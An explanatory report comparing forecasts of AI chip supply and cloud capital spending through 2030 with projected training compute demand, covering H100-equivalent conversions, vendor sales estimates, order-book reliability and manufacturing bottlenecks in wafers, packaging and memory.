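# Forecasts of AI accelerator supply and cloud capital expenditure to 2030, compared with projected training demand

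## What is being forecast, and the arithmetic behind it

Forecasts of AI accelerator supply estimate how many AI chips the semiconductor industry will make, and how many its customers will buy, through 2030. Most people who consult them want to know whether there will be enough chips by 2030 for the largest AI training runs to keep growing as they have.

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, and many of the estimates below are its own. Developers need these chips for training and inference. In training, they run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch.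 In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or write code for users.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, mainly the hyperscalers, which are the largest owners of data centers. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They buy chips out of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. A forecast of their capex is therefore an indirect forecast of chip purchases.

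*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of over 500 systems, reports that the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1× per year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* extends roughly that pace to the end of the decade. Sales of new computing power have grown more slowly, by about 2.5× per year since 2024, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Over five years, 4× annual growth produces a thousandfold increase, while 2.5× produces about a hundredfold. The biggest developers can sustain the faster pace at first by taking a larger share of the world's chips or running them for longer, but both options have limits.

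### The size of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into one model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is a rate, FLOP per second or FLOP/s, which looks nearly identical in print and means something quite different. One formula connects them:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

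Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, or idle after a fault.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, or 10^15 operations per second per chip. At 40% utilization, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds and therefore uses about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which people in the field write as 3e26. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on training trends, says Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were trained on about 100,000 H100s in 2024, possibly using about 3e26 FLOP.

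The 40% utilization figure is the least certain number in the calculation, but it can be checked against a real training run. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 1e26 operations. Epoch AI puts the actual total at 3.8e25, so utilization was about 38%. That makes 40% reasonable for clusters of this size, but it may be too high for clusters of millions of chips, since utilization falls as clusters grow.

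Because the factors multiply, a developer can trade one for another. For example, doubling the duration has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Epoch AI's projection of a 2e29 FLOP run by 2030 corresponds to 16 million H100s running for six months at 40% utilization. Repeating that calculation with the speed used above gives half the total, because Epoch AI used 2e15 FLOP/s for the same chip, though both speeds are correct.

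### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

The discrepancy comes from numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, so the 2e29 run needs 16 million H100s with 8-bit training and 32 million with 16-bit.

Published chip speeds can differ by another factor of two depending on whether they assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model. Nvidia's product page rates the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for 8-bit arithmetic and 1,979 for 16-bit, both with sparsity. A footnote in Nvidia's datasheet gives half those speeds without it, so 1,979 is both the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Using the 8-bit speed with sparsity in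 place of the 16-bit speed without it overstates the chip's speed by a factor of four.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, while about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because it relies on published specifications. For some chips, the published figures also vary. Those for the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 teraFLOP/s.

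The largest omission is memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from the high-bandwidth memory beside its processor. Epoch AI calculates that the chip has to use each one-byte parameter it fetches in about 330 multiply-and-add steps before arithmetic, rather than fetching, becomes the limit. Training reaches that threshold fairly easily because it processes large batches of text together. Inference often doesn't, since generating one word at a time for a handful of users requires fetching many parameters and doing little arithmetic with each.

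H100e is therefore a better measure of training capacity than of serving capacity. Epoch AI has built a separate index for serving that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6× in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×, according to a November 2026 entry in *Data Insights*. A forecaster who projected inference supply in H100e would have underestimated capacity at the end of that year by about 43%.

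### Chips sold and chips in place

Sales are a flow, so many chips per quarter or year. A training run draws on the stock, meaning everything already in existence:

**installed stock = all past sales − retirements**

Epoch AI assumes in its totals that no chips are retired. This causes little error while sales grow this fast, because recent shipments make up most of the stock. If growth slows before 2030, chips from 2024 and 2025 will make up a larger share of the stock just as they wear out or become uneconomic to run, and the error will grow.

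Stock and sales can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times the figure a year earlier. That implies roughly 13 million sold during 2025, on top of a stock of just under 7 million. Sales grew only 2.7×, less than the stock, because their growth had slowed. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales were growing about 6× per year in 2023, so the stock at the start of 2025 still reflected the much smaller sales of two years before.

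If sales had then stayed at 13 million a year, the stock would still have grown by about two-thirds in 2026, 40% in 2027 and nearly 30% in 2028. Using the same chip counts, one forecaster could report zero growth in sales for 2026 and another could report 67% growth in the stock. Even specialists can easily confuse the two measures. Early in 2026, Epoch AI announced that "total available computing capacity" was growing 3.3× per year, although it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales.

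Accelerators also take time to install after delivery. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

### From spending to computing power

Forecasts of capex come in dollars, so the third formula turns growth in dollars into growth in computing power:

**growth in computing power sold = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance**

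Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price. If buyers spend 70% more on chips than the year before, and each dollar buys 30% more speed, then sales of computing power grow by 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2×. Adding the two percentages instead gives 2×, which is a small error for one year, but over five years it gives 32-fold growth instead of 53-fold. Higher spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With flat budgets, annual growth in sales would drop from 2.2× to 1.3×.

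Both inputs are roughly those of the last few years, but the formula underestimates growth in 2025. Hyperscaler capex grew about 70% and new computing power grew 2.7×, which would require price-performance to have improved by nearly 60%. Two things probably explain much of the difference. Price-performance jumps when a new chip generation arrives, so a long-run average of 30% can be far off in any one year. Hyperscaler capex also only approximates chip spending, since it includes buildings and leaves out every other buyer. Epoch AI allows for this imprecision by estimating that 70% more spending yields "something like 2-3×" the capacity.

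### Dollars, units and gigawatts

Vendors tend to forecast in dollars, supply-chain analysts in units, and data-center developers in gigawatts. The conversion rates between these depend on the chip, the year and the definitions used. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for three products in the third quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Units | H100e | Chip power | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
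| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 1.37 million | 0.76 GW | $23.3 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | 0.39 million | 0.29 GW | $2.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 0.68 million | 0.28 GW | $3.0 billion |

Nvidia's B300 ranks last of the three chips by units, but its total computing power is twice that of the next chip, and its total cost is far higher than that of either of the others. The cost column mixes two kinds of price. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, whereas Amazon and Google design their own chips and pay suppliers to produce them. Amazon therefore gets nearly three times as much H100e per dollar from Trainium2 as a buyer gets from B300s, and a forecast that shifts the mix toward in-house chips will show more computing power for the same money.

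How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on which equipment the power figure includes and on the chip generation. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the server and other computing equipment brings that to about 1,450 watts, which the industry calls IT power, and cooling and power distribution raise it to about 1,700 watts for the whole building. One gigawatt therefore supports 1.4 million H100s if only the chips are counted, 690,000 if it refers to IT power, or 590,000 if it covers the whole building. With the per-chip figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a gigawatt of IT power runs enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 1.2 million H100s (1.2 million H100e), compared with 690,000 actual H100s.

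OpenAI disclosed 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a little under a tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates that the increase was about 17-fold in H100e, because most of the added power went to newer chips. The conversion requires a guess about what OpenAI's figures measure, and Epoch AI gives 90% odds that they refer to IT power rather than the power of whole buildings.

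Adding up companies' spending can count the same chip twice, because a hyperscaler records the purchase as capex and a lab that uses the chip records rent. Rent also converts to chips at a different rate than capex does. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour, or roughly $17,000 for a full year, and divides a spending rate of $3.6 billion a year by that annual price to get 209,000 H100e. Capex includes servers, networks and buildings, which a chip's purchase price leaves out, so dividing a capex forecast by a chip price gives far too many chips.

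Many H100e figures are derived from dollar figures, because Nvidia and AMD don't regularly publish how many accelerators they sell. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025) start from each company's revenue, split it among products using earnings calls and press reports, and divide by an estimated average price. For AMD's MI300X, that price is between $10,000 and $15,000, so the same revenue implies 50% more chips at the low end than at the high end. Most of the database's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

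## Accelerator sales so far and vendors' forecasts

A forecast of chip supply in 2030 has to start from the number of chips sold so far. Epoch AI's sales database is the most complete public count, and any errors in it carry over into every projection built on it.

### How revenue becomes a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* is most detailed on Nvidia, the largest seller. The steps below use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025 as an example.

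1. Start with Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing, which the company reports separately from networking equipment such as cables and switches.
2. Take off the 1% to 5% that comes from software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest among chip models, using executives' remarks on earnings calls. For this quarter, Blackwell brought in about $11 billion.
4. Divide by an estimated price. Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time. At $37,000 each, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips.
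5. Convert to H100e. A B200 counts as about 2.5, so the total is roughly 750,000 H100e.
6. Repeat the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. The median becomes the estimate, and the middle 90% of results becomes the uncertainty range.

The price range alone moves the answer in this example from 660,000 to 840,000 H100e.

Nvidia has only once released figures that allow a good check of these estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

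Epoch AI's Hopper estimate agrees with Nvidia's figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted its prices. According to its *Changelog*, staff found a bug in January 2026 that had applied higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed the count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which returned the total to almost what it had been. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is a better guide to the model's error, and Nvidia is the vendor with the best data, so errors for other vendors may be larger.

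AMD reports a single revenue figure for data-center chips that combines its Instinct accelerators with server CPUs. It said Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to guess the split. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI put accelerators at 25% to 40% of the $3.24 billion total, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, not including uncertainty about prices.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

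Google designs its TPUs, but Broadcom, a chip company, turns the designs into finished products and orders them from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips. Epoch AI therefore works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and the rest came from networking. Google probably accounted for around $12 billion of the $13 billion.

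Google's TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom for them by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom around $5,000. At a 60% gross margin, that is 40% of the price, so Google pays about $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000, with a range from $9,800 to $14,700.

The mix of chip models is the weakest input to these estimates. A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100 and a v7 nearly three times that, and Google doesn't disclose how many of each it buys. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026 about how quickly production switches to each new model, its estimate of Google's computing power rose 36%, while its estimates of the number of chips and their cost rose only 5% and 3%.

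The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 had a larger error. Epoch AI first used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two data centers Amazon built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million of the chips. It assumed that this was about half of all those in use, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026 Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, well below that range, and Epoch AI cut its estimate in March.

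Morgan Stanley had already made a better estimate in early 2025, when it forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year based on the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside for them. You et al. thought this forecast looked too low, but it closely fits Amazon's disclosure. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total, so it matters much more for estimates of Amazon's supply than for estimates of overall supply.

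Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, combines other analysts' counts, which disagree widely. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips range from 200,000, a US Commerce Department figure that may cover only chips made entirely in China, to about 805,000, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses 800,000 chips, equal to 530,000 H100e. Its count for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is more certain because the company publishes unit sales. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, each of which counts as about a quarter of an H100. Its total for the year was 29,000 H100e, roughly what Nvidia was selling every day.

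The database leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's accelerators and those of startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### The record so far

The total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is higher than the first one Epoch AI published. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the January 2026 post that launched the database, put the total at more than 15 million. Most of the difference is because the Nvidia data at that time ended in October 2025 and the TPU figures were later revised upward.

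The next table gives sales for the first nine months of 2025, the latest period for which Epoch AI had complete data when it published its quarterly table. Amazon's row uses the corrected Trainium2 count.

| Vendor | H100e sold, January–September 2025 | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6.0 million | 65% | Reported computing revenue |
| Google | 1.9 million | 20% | Broadcom's AI revenue |
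| Amazon | 0.5 million | 6% | Amazon's unit disclosure |
| AMD | 0.5 million | 5% | Estimated share of data-center revenue |
| Huawei | 0.4 million | 4% | Other analysts' counts |

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

Epoch AI's estimate of sales growth fell from 3.3× per year in early 2026 to 2.5× in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). The earlier estimate came from a single exponential trend fitted to every quarter since the start of 2022, so it averaged the boom of 2023 with the slower years on either side. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, sales rose 5.9-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, but only 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The later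 analysis treats the period since 2024 separately, so its lower figure doesn't mean that sales slowed during 2026.

A change in coverage also raised the 3.3× figure slightly. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in the first quarter of 2024, so the total jumps when they appear. Epoch AI expected little effect because it believed they made less than 10% of chips then, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the H100e for that quarter. Fitting the trend to Nvidia and Google alone lowers the annual growth factor by roughly a tenth. The lower factor is well inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×, but the choice of rate matters in a long forecast. Over five years, growth of 3.3× a year multiplies annual sales nearly 400-fold, about four times as much as growth of 2.5× a year.

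Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024. Epoch AI finds some sign of this, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and a pause between chip generations could explain it. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026. In November, Nvidia reported that Rubin systems had since shipped. In the quarter to October 25, its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, and its total revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter.

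Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the second, according to Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100e.

Growth over the full year was slower than the doubling in three months suggests. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was about 780,000 TPUs, with 0.8 million H100e of computing power. A year later, the number of chips had barely changed, but their computing power had grown 2.5×, the same rate as the whole market, because Google had replaced small, cheap chips with large, expensive ones. A forecast of TPU supply based on the number of units would have shown almost no growth.

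### What vendors and analysts expect

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia could see $500 billion in sales of Blackwell and early Rubin systems through the end of 2026, or about 10 million chips, counting each package as one chip. In March 2026 he raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through the end of 2027. That total counts from the first Blackwell sales, so a large part of it has already been sold. By a rough tally of Nvidia's data-center revenue since early 2025, the company would come close to $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if sales stayed at the level of the October 2026 quarter. The March figure is therefore more useful as a minimum than as a forecast of growth.

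TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so its outlook covers most of the market. In January 2026 it forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by an average of between 55% and 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. At 57% a year, revenue would rise about 9.5-fold. If computing power per dollar also improved 30% a year, the amount of computing power sold would grow about 35-fold over the five years. The trend of 2.5× a year would give nearly 100-fold growth. Taken literally, TSMC's forecast implies a marked slowdown before 2030, especially since growth in 2025 was above the forecast average and later years would therefore have to average less.

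TSMC's forecasts have tended to be cautious, though. A year earlier, it forecast growth in the mid-forties percent for the same period. Accelerators made up a mid-teens percentage of its revenue in 2024, and Morgan (2026), in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*, puts AI chips at about a third by mid-2026. The two figures may be based on different definitions of AI chips. Even so, TSMC's total revenue grew by more than a third in 2025, so its accelerator revenue must be growing much faster than 57%.

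Broadcom's forecasts extend only about a year ahead. Its AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and it expected $21.7 billion in the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said AI revenue could double in 2027. These figures include networking chips, which have made up about a third of the total. Growth no longer depends on Google's own demand alone. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

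AMD told investors in November 2025 that it expected its data-center AI revenue to grow more than 80% a year over the following three to five years. Nvidia's data-center revenue has just grown 110% in a year from a far larger base. *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully* (Morgan, August 2026) found little sign of AMD taking market share from Nvidia in AI systems. Which company wins a given sale hardly affects world supply, since both depend on TSMC's factories.

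Outside analysts are more optimistic about TPUs, but their forecasts are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) reports that UBS forecast 3.7 million shipments for 2026. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* cites other analysts who expected 4.3 million in 2026 and more than 35 million by 2028. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 485,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and 800,000 in the third. If the first quarter was no larger than the second, Broadcom would have to ship more than 1.9 million in the fourth to reach even the UBS figure. The analysts may be counting chips when TSMC makes them, before Broadcom ships them, or including TPUs that Google gets through other partners. Otherwise, both forecasts for 2026 look too high.

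The figures for 2028 also conflict. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales that year. At today's price of about $12,000, that would buy 11.5 million chips, about a third of the 35 million in the other forecast. The dollar estimate may leave out the TPUs that Google keeps for itself, which would explain part of the gap. Neither figure is reliable enough to depend on heavily in a forecast for 2030.

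Huawei reportedly planned to double its output of the Ascend 910C in 2026, from about 300,000 to 600,000. SemiAnalysis, however, thinks Huawei already made more than 600,000 in 2025. At about 0.77 H100e per chip, 600,000 chips would add around 460,000 H100e, less than 25% of the TPU capacity Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026. Even a large percentage error in the estimate of Huawei's output therefore changes the world total very little, although it matters a great deal for China.

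The main figures use different units and cover different periods. The Trainium row is an old forecast, but it can be checked against what Amazon has since disclosed.

| Date | Forecaster | What it measures | Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar. 2026 | Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin sales, cumulative dollars | At least $1 trillion | End of 2027 |
| Jan. 2026 | TSMC | AI accelerator revenue, dollars | Mid-to-high 50s % growth a year | 2024–2029 |
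| Sept. 2026 | Broadcom | AI chip revenue, dollars, including networking | $21.7 billion next quarter, then possibly doubling | 2027 |
| Nov. 2025 | AMD | Data-center AI revenue, dollars | More than 80% growth a year | 3–5 years |
| Oct. 2025 | Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin, cumulative chips | About 10 million | End of 2026 |
| Feb. 2026 | UBS | TPUs, chips | 3.7 million | 2026 |
| 2026 | Analysts cited by Rallies | TPUs, chips | 4.3 million, rising to over 35 million | 2026 and 2028 |
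| Oct. 2026 | Analyst cited by Parekh | TPU sales, dollars | $138 billion | 2028 |
| Feb. 2025 | Morgan Stanley | Trainium2 and Trainium3, chips | 1.1 million and 180,000 | 2025 |
| 2025 | Huawei, as Bloomberg reported | Ascend 910C, chips | About 600,000 | 2026 |
| 2025 | Cambricon, as Bloomberg reported | All accelerators, chips | 500,000 | 2026 |

Only TSMC's and AMD's forecasts could extend to 2029. TSMC's ends that year, while AMD's covers three to five years and so ends between late 2028 and late 2030. Both are growth rates for revenue. None of the forecasts in the table gives a number of chips beyond 2028, so any number for 2030 is an extrapolation.

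### How much an order is worth

Vendors support their forecasts with their order books, the purchases customers have already agreed to make. Order books are good evidence for the next few quarters. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a vendor with a long queue can sell what it makes even if some buyers drop out. Output then depends on factories, packaging and memory.

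Orders for 2028 are much less firm. Broadcom said in 2026 that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. But Broadcom's filing made the use of that capacity depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

Commitments this large also assume that the customer will grow very fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing describes about $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Spending $800 billion would take 20 years at that rate, or about two and a half years if its spending keeps growing 4× per year, as it has recently. Because the contracts assume Anthropic's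 growth, they can't serve as independent evidence that it will happen.

Several vendors' forecasts now rely on the same handful of such customers, and the vendors help them pay. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone on more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion of financing, for one gigawatt, closed in June 2026. At 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, the figure for Nvidia's GB200 generation, 20 gigawatts would hold 24 million H100e, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. In 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installed 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and met other targets. Both vendors thus helped to create the demand in their order books. The chips may still be built and used, but these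 orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a buyer spending its own profits.

Shortages also inflate order books, because a buyer who expects to receive only half of what it asks for has a reason to ask for twice as much, or to place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Inflated orders made demand look secure to Cisco, the networking company, which wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory when that demand vanished in 2001. Analysts who add up announcements can also count the same TPU more than once, because it can appear in Broadcom's orders, Google's sales and Anthropic's commitments.

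While other buyers are waiting for chips, a cancelled order mainly means that one of them gets the chip instead. This protects vendors if one customer fails, but not if confidence falls across the market and the waiting buyers cut back too. Governments can also remove demand suddenly. In April 2025, new US export controls blocked sales of the MI308, a chip AMD had designed for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge.

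Vendors gain from optimistic forecasts, which support the share price, reassure customers that the product line will last and help persuade suppliers to add capacity. Sales can fall far short of these forecasts. Intel missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi accelerators in 2024, then projected 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, worth around $3 billion. By mid-2025 it had disclosed writing off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it met the 2025 projection.

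A forecast deserves more trust when the forecaster would lose money if it were too high. TSMC has to build factories years before they bring in revenue, so it would be left with idle plants if it overestimated demand. Nvidia takes a similar but smaller risk when it commits to buy parts in advance. Those commitments were already about $50 billion in October 2025, when its quarterly revenue was half what it is now.

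## Wafers, packaging and memory as limits on chip output

Manufacturers can ship only as many accelerators as the scarcest component allows. That component has changed more than once since 2024, so a forecaster who assumes this year's shortage will last until 2030 will probably be wrong about which component limits supply then.

### From wafer to server

Accelerators are made on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimeters across, in factories called fabs. Each wafer holds many copies of a circuit. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process by a nominal size in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips with its 5 nm family of processes and Rubin chips with its 3 nm family. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with Samsung and Intel as the main alternatives.

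TSMC projects the circuit patterns for a chip's finest layers onto the wafer with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of these machines. Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, the source of many of the estimates below.

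Over the next one to four weeks, technicians test the finished wafer and cut it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. Yield, the fraction of dies that work, is typically 50% to 85% at advanced nodes, and it is lower for larger dies because they are more likely to contain a defect.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Memory makers need fabs too, so they can't expand much faster than TSMC.

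TSMC then sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. TSMC calls this advanced packaging CoWoS. ASE and Amkor take on some of the work, and Intel sells an alternative called EMIB. Packaging has been quicker to expand than fabs. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges put CoWoS capacity at 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 two years later. A packaging failure is expensive because it also destroys the logic dies and memory stacks.

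After final tests, server builders such as Quanta install the accelerators in servers and racks. These builders don't need the dust-free cleanrooms that fabs do, so they can usually add assembly lines in months. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator.

### The bottom-up formula

Analysts can estimate output from these parts without looking at anyone's sales:

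**accelerators = the smallest of the wafer limit, the packaging limit and the HBM limit**

**each limit = capacity × accelerators per unit of capacity × yield × share going to AI**

The unit of capacity is a wafer for logic and packaging, and a stack or a gigabit for memory. The formula takes the smallest limit, so 50% more packaging capacity adds no accelerators while logic wafers are scarcer.

Suppose that all the AI capacity available in late 2026 went to Rubin. Global Semi Research expects TSMC's 3 nm capacity in Taiwan to exceed 200,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), puts AI's share of 3 nm output in 2026 at just under 60%. It also calculates that about 109,000 wafers would make 0.7 million Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer.

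That is surprisingly few, because a wafer has room for more than 50 of the largest dies and a Rubin uses two. The figure probably also covers the CPUs and networking chips that go with each GPU, many of which also need 3 nm wafers.

Epoch AI expects 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026. The four largest US designers of AI chips have recently used about 85% of all CoWoS wafers. The two processor dies and eight memory stacks in a Rubin package cover about 2,700 square millimeters. Once gaps and smaller dies are included, roughly 12 such packages would fit on a wafer. The example assumes that 90% of them work.

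Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 2.9 billion a month. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits.

| Component | Monthly capacity | Share to AI | Rubins per unit | Packaging yield | Rubins a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 200,000 wafers | 60% | 6.4 | Not applied separately | 770,000 |
| CoWoS packaging | 100,000 wafers | 85% | 12 | 90% | 920,000 |
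| HBM | 2.9 billion gigabits | Nearly all | 1 per 2,304 gigabits | 90% | 1.1 million |

Wafers set the lowest limit here, at 770,000 Rubins a month. Whether packaging or memory is the next lowest is uncertain. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites the research firm TrendForce's estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. These estimates would raise the packaging limit to between 1.1 and 1.3 million Rubins a month, level with the memory limit or above it.

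Total accelerator output can exceed the limit set by 3 nm wafer supply, because Nvidia is still shipping more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026 and Blackwells use no 3 nm wafers. Blackwells do use packaging and memory, so the supply of those still limits total output.

### How SemiAnalysis estimates supply

SemiAnalysis makes this kind of calculation for more than 85 products from 22 vendors, with forecasts to 2030. According to the product's sales page, *Accelerator & HBM Model*, the firm's analysts add up how many units the supply chain could make, using wafer starts, packaging orders and memory makers' production plans. They separately track how many units each vendor ships. They then reconcile the two counts, and a gap between them is an early sign of a shortage.

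For memory, the model is detailed enough to include the number of dies on each supplier's wafers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, the model also tracks each supplier's capacity for the vertical connections that join the dies in a stack.

SemiAnalysis sells the model to chip companies, cloud companies and investors, who use it to predict the revenue of the firms it covers. These customers have good reason to want accurate numbers, but nobody else can check most of the inputs. Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025, based on TSMC's revenue, provides a partial check. Its quarterly figures were only 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

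### Which step is the limit, from 2024 to 2030

Packaging was the first bottleneck in this period. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the four companies' share fell to about 85%.

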